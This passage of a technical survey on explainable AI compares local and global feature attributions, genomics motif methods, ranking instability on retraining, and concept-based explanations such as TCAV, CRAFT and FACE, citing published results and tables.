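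Averaging shrinks rare effects the most. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, mention watermarks that appeared on about 20% of the horse photographs in a well-known training set. If a watermark raised the output by 2 in each of those photographs, its average effect over all the horse photographs would be about 0.4.

Their own method averages saliency within named parts of an image, such as "eyes" or "ears", and then pools the results by name. This avoids the problem that the same pixel shows different things in different photographs, but it still requires a choice about how to treat images in which a part is missing. The segmentation model found teeth in 26 of 100 chihuahua photographs. Across those 26, teeth had an average rank of 2.65, second only to the eyes. When teeth were ranked last in the other 74, they fell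 to ninth of 12 parts. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures how much teeth matter when they are visible, and the second measures how much they matter across the class.

### Local and global orders in a deletion test

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, compared local and global explanations while keeping the units and the vocabulary the same. They trained small neural networks on one synthetic and four real tabular datasets, including census records and credit applications, and scored the features with Integrated Gradients and two approximations of SHAP. Their global score for a feature was the mean absolute value of its local scores. They then replaced features one at a time, most important first, and tracked how fast the model's performance fell. The local version ranked the features separately for each input, while the global version used the same ranking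 for all inputs.

The table gives the area between the resulting curve and the curve for removal in random order, averaged over datasets, scoring methods and ways of replacing a feature. A larger area is better. Each row shows the result for a different baseline used by the scoring methods.

| Baseline | Local order | Global order |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar training examples | 0.037 | 0.087 |
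| Median of each feature | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Sample of the training data | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Sample from the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The global order did better with the two poor baselines, but the local order did much better with the two good ones, and its area was about twice as large with the opposite-class baseline. The global order hardly improved from the second row to the fourth, although the local scores it was built from clearly did. This is what we would expect if averaging removes errors from bad scores but removes real differences between inputs from good ones.

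Two details complicate the comparison. The published algorithm sorts local scores from highest to lowest with their signs, but the global scores have no signs. Some of the local advantage may therefore come from knowing which features support the prediction, rather than from explaining one input at a time. The averages also include a replacement method that moves each feature to its most distant value. Hameed and colleagues found that this method often pushed performance below that of a model trained on shuffled labels, which suggests that the altered inputs were unlike anything in training. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations covering many inputs are generally more faithful.

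### Pooling several methods on one input

Averaging can also reduce error without any change of scope. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, combine the scores that several methods give for the same input. For infidelity and other measures based on squared error, they prove that

error of the average = average error of the methods − spread of the methods around their average

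For example, with the earlier function f = 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃, gradient times input gave scores of 2, 1 and 1, and Integrated Gradients gave 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The average of the two is 2, 0.75 and 0.75.

| Infidelity | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Removing every possible set | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

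When the test removes every possible set, the average has a lower error than either method, because one overstates the joint effects and the other understates the individual ones. When the test removes single features, the average has a lower error than the two methods' mean of 0.083, but a higher one than gradient times input, which makes no error there. Averaging is a safe choice when the best method is unknown. It does not reduce the error when all the methods make the same mistake, because the spread between them is then zero.

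Decker and colleagues also choose the weights for each input by minimising the quality measure directly. On the image network VGG16, they measured how much the attribution scores changed under small random changes to the input, where lower is better. The plain gradient scored 0.99, a simple average of seven methods 0.60, and the optimised average 0.42. The best single method, Guided Backpropagation, scored 0.52, which was better than the simple average that included it. These figures measure stability, not faithfulness. Choosing the weights for low infidelity instead gave 0.64, which is less stable than the simple average.

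### Noisy maps of DNA and RNA

Genomics researchers have dealt with these problems for years. Their networks take a sequence of bases, the four chemical letters of DNA or RNA, and predict a measurement such as how strongly a protein binds to that sequence. Biologists want to know which motifs the networks rely on. A motif is a short pattern that recurs in many sequences, often because a particular protein attaches to it.

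Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, give two reasons why attribution maps for single sequences are noisy. First, training rewards accurate predictions but not smoothness, so the output can change erratically around a given sequence even if the network predicts well. Second, each position holds exactly one of four bases, but a gradient also covers changes that no real sequence can undergo, such as a small increase in all four bases at once. Correcting the gradient can reduce this second kind of noise on a single sequence, so reducing noise does not always require pooling.

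Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, measured how often such maps highlight the right place. Their network finds the sites where cells start translating a gene into protein. They took 1,195 sequences that it had correctly recognised as start sites and tried every single-base change at 200 positions, making 717,000 changes. Of these, 18,682 reversed the prediction. For each of those altered sequences, they computed attributions and checked whether the highest score fell on the codon (group of three bases) containing the change. If the change was in the Kozak sequence, a known pattern around the start site, a highest score anywhere in that pattern counted as correct.

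| Changes that reversed the prediction | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.1% | 44.3% | 7.0% |
| In the Kozak sequence | 46.7% | 46.0% | 13.3% |
| After the start site, creating a stop codon | 97.9% | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| After the start site, all others | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, did best of the seven methods overall. After the start site, its success rate averaged 50.2%, but it found nearly every new stop codon, the signal that ends translation, and almost none of the other changes. The low figures are partly due to the test. If a sequence was already close to the decision threshold, a small change could reverse the prediction without contributing the most to it, so a faithful map would have its highest score elsewhere.

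Pooling these maps position by position would not work, because a motif can occur anywhere in a sequence. TF-MoDISco looks for recurring patterns instead. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe these steps:

1. Compute a score for every base in every sequence, and estimate what score each of the other three bases would get in its place.
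2. Add up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence, and keep windows whose totals stand out from noise, for example from totals on shuffled sequences.
3. Take the highest window, extend it a little on both sides, discard windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeat. The resulting segments are called seqlets.
4. If the network predicts several things, group the seqlets by which outputs they affect and in which direction.
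5. Within each group, cluster the seqlets that resemble each other. Each cluster gives one motif.

Random noise is unlikely to produce the same pattern in hundreds of sequences, so it rarely forms a cluster. But an error that the attribution method makes at every copy of a motif would survive, and a motif that never gets high scores would not enter the clustering. Rare patterns can also disappear, because by default step 4 keeps a separate group only if it has at least 100 seqlets or 1% of them, whichever is smaller.

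### Inserting a motif into many sequences

Clustering finds candidate motifs but does not measure their effects. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, do this by inserting a motif into many sequences and averaging the change in the prediction:

I = (1/N) · Σ [ f(xₙ with the motif) − f(xₙ) ]

To measure a motif's average effect, researchers usually take 1,000 artificial sequences with realistic proportions of bases but otherwise random content, so that the effects of other patterns average out. They run the network on each sequence with and without the motif, and the difference in output is the motif's exact effect in that sequence. The averaging is over the motif's surroundings, not over errors in an attribution method.

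Koo and colleagues applied this to networks that predict how strongly proteins bind to RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible pattern of six bases. The pattern with the largest average effect was UGCAUG, the binding site known from laboratory work. They also changed this site one base at a time, and the average effects of the variants correlated significantly with laboratory measurements of binding strength. Inserting one, two or three copies raised the prediction by roughly equal steps, unless the copies were too close together, a relationship that a map with one score per base could not have shown directly.

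A single average is not enough for the protein VTS1. Its motif occurs in both strongly and weakly binding sequences, because RNA folds back on itself and the protein recognises the motif in a loop but not in a paired stem. An average over random sequences would have mixed the two cases, so Koo and colleagues built artificial sequences that would fold into a stem and a loop, and computed separate averages for the motif in each. The network predicted stronger binding when the motif was in the loop, so it had apparently learned about folding from the sequence alone.

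Single-sequence maps still helped the researchers decide what to test. In maps for many proteins, they noticed high scores for the bases G and C near one end of the sequence. To measure this effect, they inserted GCGCGC at either end, with a known motif in the middle, and found an effect at that same end in nearly all of the 244 experiments in their dataset. Its cause is unknown, and it may be an artefact of the laboratory procedure.

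*TSPTFBS 2.0* (2023), a tool for predicting where proteins bind to plant DNA, combines the two approaches. It finds motifs with TF-MoDISco, then inserts each one at five positions in 1,000 sequences without a binding site and averages the effects.

The success of these methods is only weak evidence that covering more inputs helps. Global importance analysis covers more inputs than a map of one sequence, but it also scores a whole motif instead of single bases and measures an effect instead of estimating it. Inserting the motif into just one sequence would provide the last two advantages.

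### Rankings that change on retraining

Pooling over inputs leaves a further problem unsolved, which appears when someone trains the same kind of model again. If two features carry nearly the same information, a network can rely on either, and chance events in training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

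- It is faithful, meaning that it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model relies more on j.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It decides every pair, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose that training can produce one model that relies more on j and another that relies more on k. A ranking without ties must put either j or k first, say j. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the second model, but a faithful ranking would put k first.

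The theorem applies to global scores such as mean absolute SHAP values, and experiments show how common the problem is. Caraker and colleagues repeatedly trained models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its two features ranked in a different order in more than 10% of comparisons between retrained models. For XGBoost, 37% of the pairs were unstable, and for neural networks 87%. Two nearly interchangeable measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 48% of comparisons for XGBoost and 40% for the networks. Errors in estimating the SHAP values explain little of this instability. When the researchers kept one network fixed and repeated only the estimate, 11% of pairs were unstable and the two size measurements never swapped order.

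Some of the XGBoost figure reflects changes in the data, since each run also used a different train-test split. With the split fixed, 23% of pairs were unstable. Correlation alone is not enough to make rankings flip. On a set of real consumer loans, the features in each correlated pair differed clearly in importance, and none of the rankings flipped.

Each ranking may still correctly describe the model it came from, which is what someone auditing one deployed model needs. The instability matters to someone who wants to learn about tumours from the ranking, or who expects an explanation to hold after the model is next updated.

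Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores and so leaves some pairs unranked. This can take a lot of models. For the two tumour measurements, averages of ten models disagreed as often as single models did (45%), and averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but only 50 models were available, so this figure probably comes from comparing one average with itself.

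Averaging over models also changes what is being explained. In a simulated lending system with 25 equally plausible models, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Averaging over all 25 gives each applicant one consistent reason, but the lender used only one model, and the averaged reason may not be the main reason that model rejected them.

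Averaging over inputs can make rankings less stable, although Caraker and colleagues also argue that local rankings are at least as unstable as global ones. A feature's score does vary at least as much between models on a typical single input as it does after averaging. But rankings also depend on the gap between two features' scores, which averaging can shrink. Suppose feature j scores 3 on half of the inputs and 1 on the rest, feature k does the reverse, and retraining shifts each score by up to 0.1. The order never changes on any single input, but the global scores are both about 2, so the small shifts determine their order and each retraining can flip it.

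### How hard the explanations are to compute

Local and global explanations also differ in how much computation they require. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study sufficient subsets of features. A subset is sufficient for one input if fixing its features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest subset of each kind.

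| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem solvable in polynomial time stays manageable as the number of features grows. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

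For linear models, the local problem is easier than the global one. The weights and the input's values give each feature's exact contribution, so a program can select features by contribution until the others can no longer reverse the prediction. The global problem has no such shortcut because the same subset must work for all inputs.

The order reverses for trees and networks because a single input can have a huge number of minimal sufficient subsets, while a model has only one minimal global subset. In the earlier example, an alarm sounds if any of d sensors detects smoke. When all of them do, each sensor alone is sufficient, so there are d equally small explanations. The global subset has to contain every sensor, since each one decides the outcome when the others detect nothing. More generally, the minimal global subset is the list of features that can change the output on at least one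 input. A program can try to remove features in any order and will always end with the same list. The global question is easier here partly because the answer contains so little information. For an image classifier, the list might include nearly every pixel.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, replace the guarantee with a probability. For an input x and a subset K of at most k features, the local score is the probability that a random input matching x on K gets the same prediction as x. The global score is the average local score over all x. They give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a subset whose global score is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. The algorithm only needs to run the model, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of features when k, ε and the number of values per feature are fixed. For single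 inputs, earlier work had shown that even roughly approximating the size of the smallest subset with a given score is intractable for networks and trees. The contrast is large, though not an exact one, because the global result fixes the subset's size and the single-input result fixes its score.

Averaging helps because it turns the global score into a simple formula. Code the two possible predictions as +1 and −1, and let m(x) be the average prediction over all inputs that match x on K. The average probability of a different prediction is then

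error(K) = ½ · (1 − E[m(x)²])

Suppose the prediction is the product of two features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing one feature leaves m at zero and the error at ½, the same as knowing nothing, while knowing both makes m equal to the prediction and reduces the error to 0. Since neither feature reduces the error on its own, a greedy search that adds one feature at a time stops without adding either. The new algorithm instead breaks the model's output into a sum of patterns, each involving a set of features. The squared sizes of these patterns add up to 1, so only a limited number can be large, and random sampling can find the large ones.

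On artificial functions of this kind, the new algorithm found the best subset in all 130 runs, while the greedy search found it in 7 of 120. On small networks trained on five real datasets, the new algorithm found the best subset in 138 of 150 runs, compared with 110 for the greedy search. The practical gain on these networks was slight, because the greedy search's error was always within 0.018 of the best. The greedy search also finished in a fraction of a second, whereas the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features.

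Even the best subset can describe individual cases poorly. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three yes-or-no features were being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being under 25. Their average error was 0.138, which would result if the three answers determined the prediction for 72% of inputs and left both outcomes equally likely for the other 28%. The average also includes impossible cases, because the algorithm assumes that features are independent and so generates some random inputs describing a person who is both over 31 and under 25.

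## How shared concepts are found and scored

Pooling over photographs requires units that mean the same thing in each one. The named parts that Hinns and Martens used do this, but they come from a separate segmentation model and may not match anything the network distinguishes. Concept methods instead look for shared units in the network's own activations. An analyst can name a concept and test whether the output responds to it, or have a program search for patterns that recur across many images.

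### Testing a concept that someone has named

The class-wide concept score that Kim and colleagues introduced is called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether "striped" matters for zebras, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect images of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data, and a batch of random images. For one of the classes in the paper, 30 images per concept were enough.
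2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It places a flat boundary between them. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept direction v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the zebra logit rises in the direction v.
5. Repeat from step 3 with fresh batches of random images, typically for 500 runs, and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

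The last step is necessary because the classifier returns a direction for any collection of images, even a meaningless one. A random direction is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it, so such scores average 0.5, but a single run can land far from that. In the last layer before the logits, almost any direction scores exactly 0 or 1, because the logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations and its slope in a given direction is the same for every photograph. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras at one layer, but the repeated runs showed that the score was spurious. Repeated runs can show that an effect is consistent but not that it is large, so an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs would easily pass.

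Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines, while others revealed biases, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". The paper also covers a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight. A heat map of one retina would not have shown the problem as too much weight on a particular medical sign.

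The concept's direction depends on the example images, including anything they share besides the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) exploits this dependence by altering the examples so that TCAV rates polka dots as important for zebras.

### Captions printed on photographs

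To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues printed a one-word caption on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the correct class. In other versions, a random word replaced it with some probability, up to 100%. They trained four networks, each with a different share of random captions, and then tested them on photographs without captions, where only a network that relied on the picture should stay accurate.

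For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when every training caption was correct. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of random captions in training, so the networks relied more on captions when more of them were correct. The TCAV scores for the picture followed the same pattern in both classes.

Fifty people recruited online then judged saliency maps from the networks trained with 0% and 100% random captions. Each person saw maps for four images at a time, all from one network and made with either Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were. They correctly identified which of the two mattered more in 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

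This is strong evidence that people could not tell the answer from these maps, but weaker evidence about whether the maps were faithful. A map could score the caption's pixels correctly and still be hard to read. In that case, adding up the scores inside and outside the caption would have given the right answer. The researchers compared the TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy themselves, without asking people to rate them. TCAV also had the advantage of pooling over a whole class, while each person saw four images at a time.

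*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) later tested TCAV with coloured tags instead of captions. In networks trained on tagged images, TCAV gave high scores to both the object and the tag, even where accuracy showed that one mattered far more. TCAV counts the signs of the slopes but ignores their sizes, so *Visual-TCAV* combines concept directions with Integrated Gradients.

### Finding concepts without examples

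TCAV can only test concepts that someone thought of. ACE, an early method for finding them automatically, cuts images into segments and clusters the segments' activations, so each segment belongs to exactly one concept. ICE allows mixtures, but it works position by position, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom can come out as different concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, address both limitations as follows:

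1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels.
2. Cut random crops from these images, resize them and record each crop's activations at a late layer, averaged over positions. After a ReLU, none of these numbers is negative. They form the rows of a matrix A.
3. Find two smaller matrices U and W, also without negative entries, that minimise ½‖A − U·Wᵀ‖². Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains.
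4. Shrink the concepts by random amounts, rebuild the activations, run the rest of the network and measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept.
5. For a single image, trace each concept back to the pixels, which gives one heat map per concept.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the concepts "peel" and "leaf" have the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (2, 2, 3) then contains one unit of each, and a crop with activations (4, 2, 0) contains two units of peel and no leaf. Because amounts are never negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, and they tend to correspond to parts of a picture. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to summarise data with a few directions, allows negative amounts and tends to produce patterns that span the whole picture.

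Some concepts remain hard to understand because late layers merge properties that earlier layers keep separate. For these, the procedure takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer. When asked to find the odd one out among five crops, machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the finer concepts from earlier layers, experts succeeded 75% of the time and non-experts 67%, although the improvement for experts was not statistically significant.

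Step 4 uses a quantity from sensitivity analysis called the total Sobol index. If mᵢ is the random factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies concept i, then

STᵢ = E[ Var(output, with every factor except mᵢ held fixed) ] / Var(output)

If peel and leaf act independently, with peel adding at most 3 to the output and leaf at most 1, their indices are 9/10 and 1/10, because variance grows with the square of the effect. If the output is instead the product of the two factors, each index is 4/7. These sum to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect. The index is therefore useful for finding concepts that act only together, but a concept that lowers the output by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3.

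In one example from the paper, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map highlights a region without showing what about it mattered. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in training pictures of people shovelling.

Fel, Picard and colleagues also measured whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. The table gives people's accuracy after seeing each kind of explanation, divided by their accuracy without one.

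| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaf types | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people with the full CRAFT explanation predicted correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% without an explanation. But concepts alone were barely better than GradCAM, which produces only heat maps, and much of CRAFT's lead came from adding a heat map for each concept. On foxes, the concepts made people's predictions worse. The test measures usefulness, so it cannot show which explanation is most faithful.

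### Concept scores as attributions

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out that the automatic methods all solve the same problem, approximating the activations by a product U·Vᵀ, where V holds the concept directions. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V. Clustering allows one concept per row of U, PCA requires directions at right angles, CRAFT and ICE forbid negative entries, and sparse autoencoders limit how many concepts are active at once.

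Scoring the concepts is then feature attribution with concepts in place of pixels. TCAV uses the plain gradient, but an analyst could use Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad instead. Concept scores can therefore go wrong in the same ways as pixel scores.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that these choices matter less in the last layer before the logits. With concept amounts uᵢ, the logit there is

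logit = b + Σ uᵢ·gᵢ

where gᵢ is the fixed effect of one unit of concept i. Removing a concept lowers the logit by exactly uᵢ·gᵢ, whatever else is present. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and two methods based on masking all rank the concepts by this product, so no other ranking can do better on concept deletion or insertion. TCAV's gradient can fail because it leaves out the amount. If an image contains one unit of peel with an effect of 2 and four units of leaf with an effect of 1 each, the gradients put peel first, but removing leaf lowers the logit by 4 and removing peel by only 2. The reverse mistake is to treat a concept's amount as its importance, which *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls misleading because the weights can greatly enlarge or shrink the effect.

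The scores are exact because they are computed at the last layer, where each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed weight. Gradient times input would therefore be exact for single neurons too. Earlier layers have already combined the features, so a score for "peel" can be exact without showing how the network recognises peel. The formula also applies to the rebuilt activations, so anything the factorisation leaves out receives no score.

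### How often a concept leads and how often it is right

Because these scores exist for each image, an analyst can see what a class-wide score is made of. Fel (2025), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis, splits global importance into two numbers. A concept's prevalence is the share of images on which it has the highest score. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. Every image has one leading concept, so the two numbers determine the accuracy for the class:

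accuracy = Σ prevalenceₖ · reliabilityₖ

For lemons, the texture of the peel was the leading concept in 90% of the images. When "pile of round, yellow objects" led, the network was right only 40% of the time. That concept led in at most 10% of the images, so classifying all of them correctly would raise the accuracy for the class by at most 6 percentage points. The leading concepts also help explain some errors. The network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

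Low reliability doesn't prove that the concept caused the mistakes, since pictures of piled fruit may be harder for other reasons. Prevalence can also miss concepts that contribute, because a concept that always ranks second has a prevalence of zero. Fel calls these "support concepts" and discusses them in a network that recognises the colours of railway signals. Several concepts that never ranked first for a colour still contributed to its logit, and some may be shortcuts. The leading concept for white signals, a shearing distortion at the edges of the picture, was also suspicious.

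Other ways of pooling the same local scores give other rankings. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing concept explanations, defines a concept's global importance as its highest local score on any example in the class. Suppose peel contributes 2 to the logit of every lemon image, while a wedge shape contributes 5 to one image in 100 and nothing to the rest. Peel has a prevalence of 99% and a far higher mean, but the wedge has the higher maximum. The maximum helps find rare shortcuts, while the mean better describes typical behaviour.

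### The case for concepts

The argument that concept explanations hold up where pixel scores fail has three premises:

1. Networks represent properties as directions in their activations, and the same direction serves many inputs.
2. The network's decisions depend on those directions.
3. Extraction methods recover them.

If all three are true, a concept explanation uses the variables that the network computes with. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that heat maps, by contrast, show where the evidence is but not which property of that location mattered.

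For the first premise, Kim and colleagues tested their linear classifiers on images not used in training. Classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer, and those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. They also generated images, starting from random noise, that push the activations along a concept direction, and the images for "knitted" and "corgi" resembled knitwear and corgis. These results show that a direction carries information about the property across many images, but not that every property has such a direction. The days of the week in GPT-2 small are an exception.

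Information can be present without the network using it, so the second premise needs separate evidence. The caption experiment provides some, because the concept scores rose and fell with the network's reliance on the picture. Fel, Picard and colleagues provided more by removing concepts from the activations in order of importance, on over 100,000 images. The class logit fell faster when they ordered the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. In the last layer, the premise is true by construction for any direction with a nonzero weight, so the scores are needed only to show which directions matter most.

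The third premise has been the hardest to support. If extraction recovers something real, it should at least find the same concepts in different data. Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested this by extracting concepts from separate sets of 1,000 images. The table gives the range across three networks, with results averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | Change between image sets (low is good) | Relative rebuilding error (low is good) |
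|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Clustering, as in ACE | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.57 to 0.75 |

Non-negative factorisation is a reasonable compromise, nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable. But the errors are large for all three methods, so the concepts leave out much of what is in the activations. Stability also shows only that a method gives consistent results. A pattern common in the images, such as grass behind dogs, would appear in every set whether or not it affected the prediction.

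### Removing concepts and restoring them

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FACE* that methods like CRAFT can miss what matters to the model's output because they are designed only to reconstruct the activations. Suppose two neurons feed a logit. Neuron A varies between 0 and 10 and has a weight of 0.1, while neuron B varies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 5. A factorisation that drops B makes an activation error of at most 1 but can shift the logit by 5, whereas one that drops A makes an error of up to 10 but shifts the logit by at most 1. A method that minimises reconstruction error will therefore keep A, even though B can affect the logit more.

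This happens in practice. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and passed the rebuilt activations through its final layer. For images of trains, CRAFT's version preserved the right answer only 40% of the time. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the predictions:

½‖A − U·Wᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ q)

Here p and q are the class probabilities from the original and the rebuilt activations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets the weight of the KL term.

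They then ran deletion and insertion tests on concepts instead of pixels and tracked the network's accuracy. Their deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve, so a high score means that accuracy fell quickly. Many papers, including *CRAFT*, report the area below the curve, where a low score is better. The table shows the results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class.

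| Method | Rebuilding error | Change in predictions (KL) | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately but did worst on every other measure. The deletion scores imply, roughly, that the average image lost its correct label after about 13 of ICE's 25 concepts were removed, compared with 6 of CRAFT's and 3 of FACE's. This estimate assumes that an image stays misclassified once its prediction has changed. FACE's low KL is unsurprising because the method minimises it, but its training objective did not include deletion. FACE's advantage on deletion depends on the task. On photographs of faces with only four classes, it scored 0.635, barely above CRAFT's 0.604.

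More faithful concepts may also look less sensible. For people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. If FACE is right, the network may be judging age and inferring hair colour from it. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people can understand FACE's concepts.

These scores are only suitable for comparing concept methods with each other. A deletion score of 0.891 cannot be compared with a saliency map's score, because removing one concept out of 25 is a much larger change than removing one pixel out of 50,000. Setting a concept to zero may also produce activations that no real image would produce, just as greying out pixels creates inputs unlike real images.

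### Fixing the names first

CRAFT and FACE leave it to a person to decide what each concept is, and people may see different things in the same set of crops. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order and start from names. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, works like this:

1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. Filters remove the class name and near-duplicates.
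2. CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, compares each phrase with each region of each picture. To mark the region, a program draws a small red circle around it.
3. The resulting similarity maps take the place of U. The method holds them fixed and finds only the directions W that best rebuild the activations of the network under study.
4. For a new image, it holds W fixed and estimates how much of each named concept the activations contain.

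They compared it with the earlier methods on 500 ImageNet classes and on a network that recognises eye diseases from retinal photographs. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that stay the same when rebuilt activations replace the originals.

| Method | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, deletion | Retina, accuracy | Retina, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.545 | 0.990 | 0.455 |
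| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.808 | 1.000 | 0.850 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.863 |
| Language-anchored | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.954 |

On the retinal images, all four methods had nearly identical accuracy and an insertion score of 0.980, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 to 0.954. On ImageNet, FACE was still ahead. Akash and colleagues suggest that named concepts did better on retinas because signs of disease occupy small, distinct areas. ICE, CRAFT and FACE rank in the same order as in the *FACE* paper, but the two studies share an author, Bhusal.

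Methods can preserve the same predictions and still differ greatly on deletion, because the same activations can be divided into concepts in more than one way. Suppose two crops have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the logit is the sum of the two numbers. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild both crops perfectly, and so do the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Removing the top concept from the crop (2, 1) lowers the logit from 3 to 1 with the first pair of directions, and from 3 to 0 with the second. A high deletion score therefore partly reflects how few concepts a method uses for each image. This is a problem for the third premise, because a perfect rebuild does not show which pair of directions the network uses, if it uses either.

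Akash and colleagues argue that language helps settle the choice. When they let the method learn U instead of fixing it to the similarity maps, accuracy stayed at 1.000 but deletion on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The names clearly did more than label concepts the method would have found anyway. It is less clear that their meaning was responsible, since fixing U to any smooth maps might have helped. Anchoring the decomposition to phrases from an unrelated class would separate the two explanations.

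## Whether concept explanations pass the same tests

An explanation built from the wrong concepts should score badly, just as randomising a network should change its saliency maps. But in tests of concept explanations, several common quality measures hardly changed when researchers used random concepts or even a random network.

### What it means to delete a concept

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reviewed earlier methods for finding concepts automatically and found that each came with its own test of faithfulness. Most are deletion tests, but they delete concepts in different ways. ACE greys out a concept's pixels, MCD paints over them to match the surroundings, and CRAFT sets the concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations.

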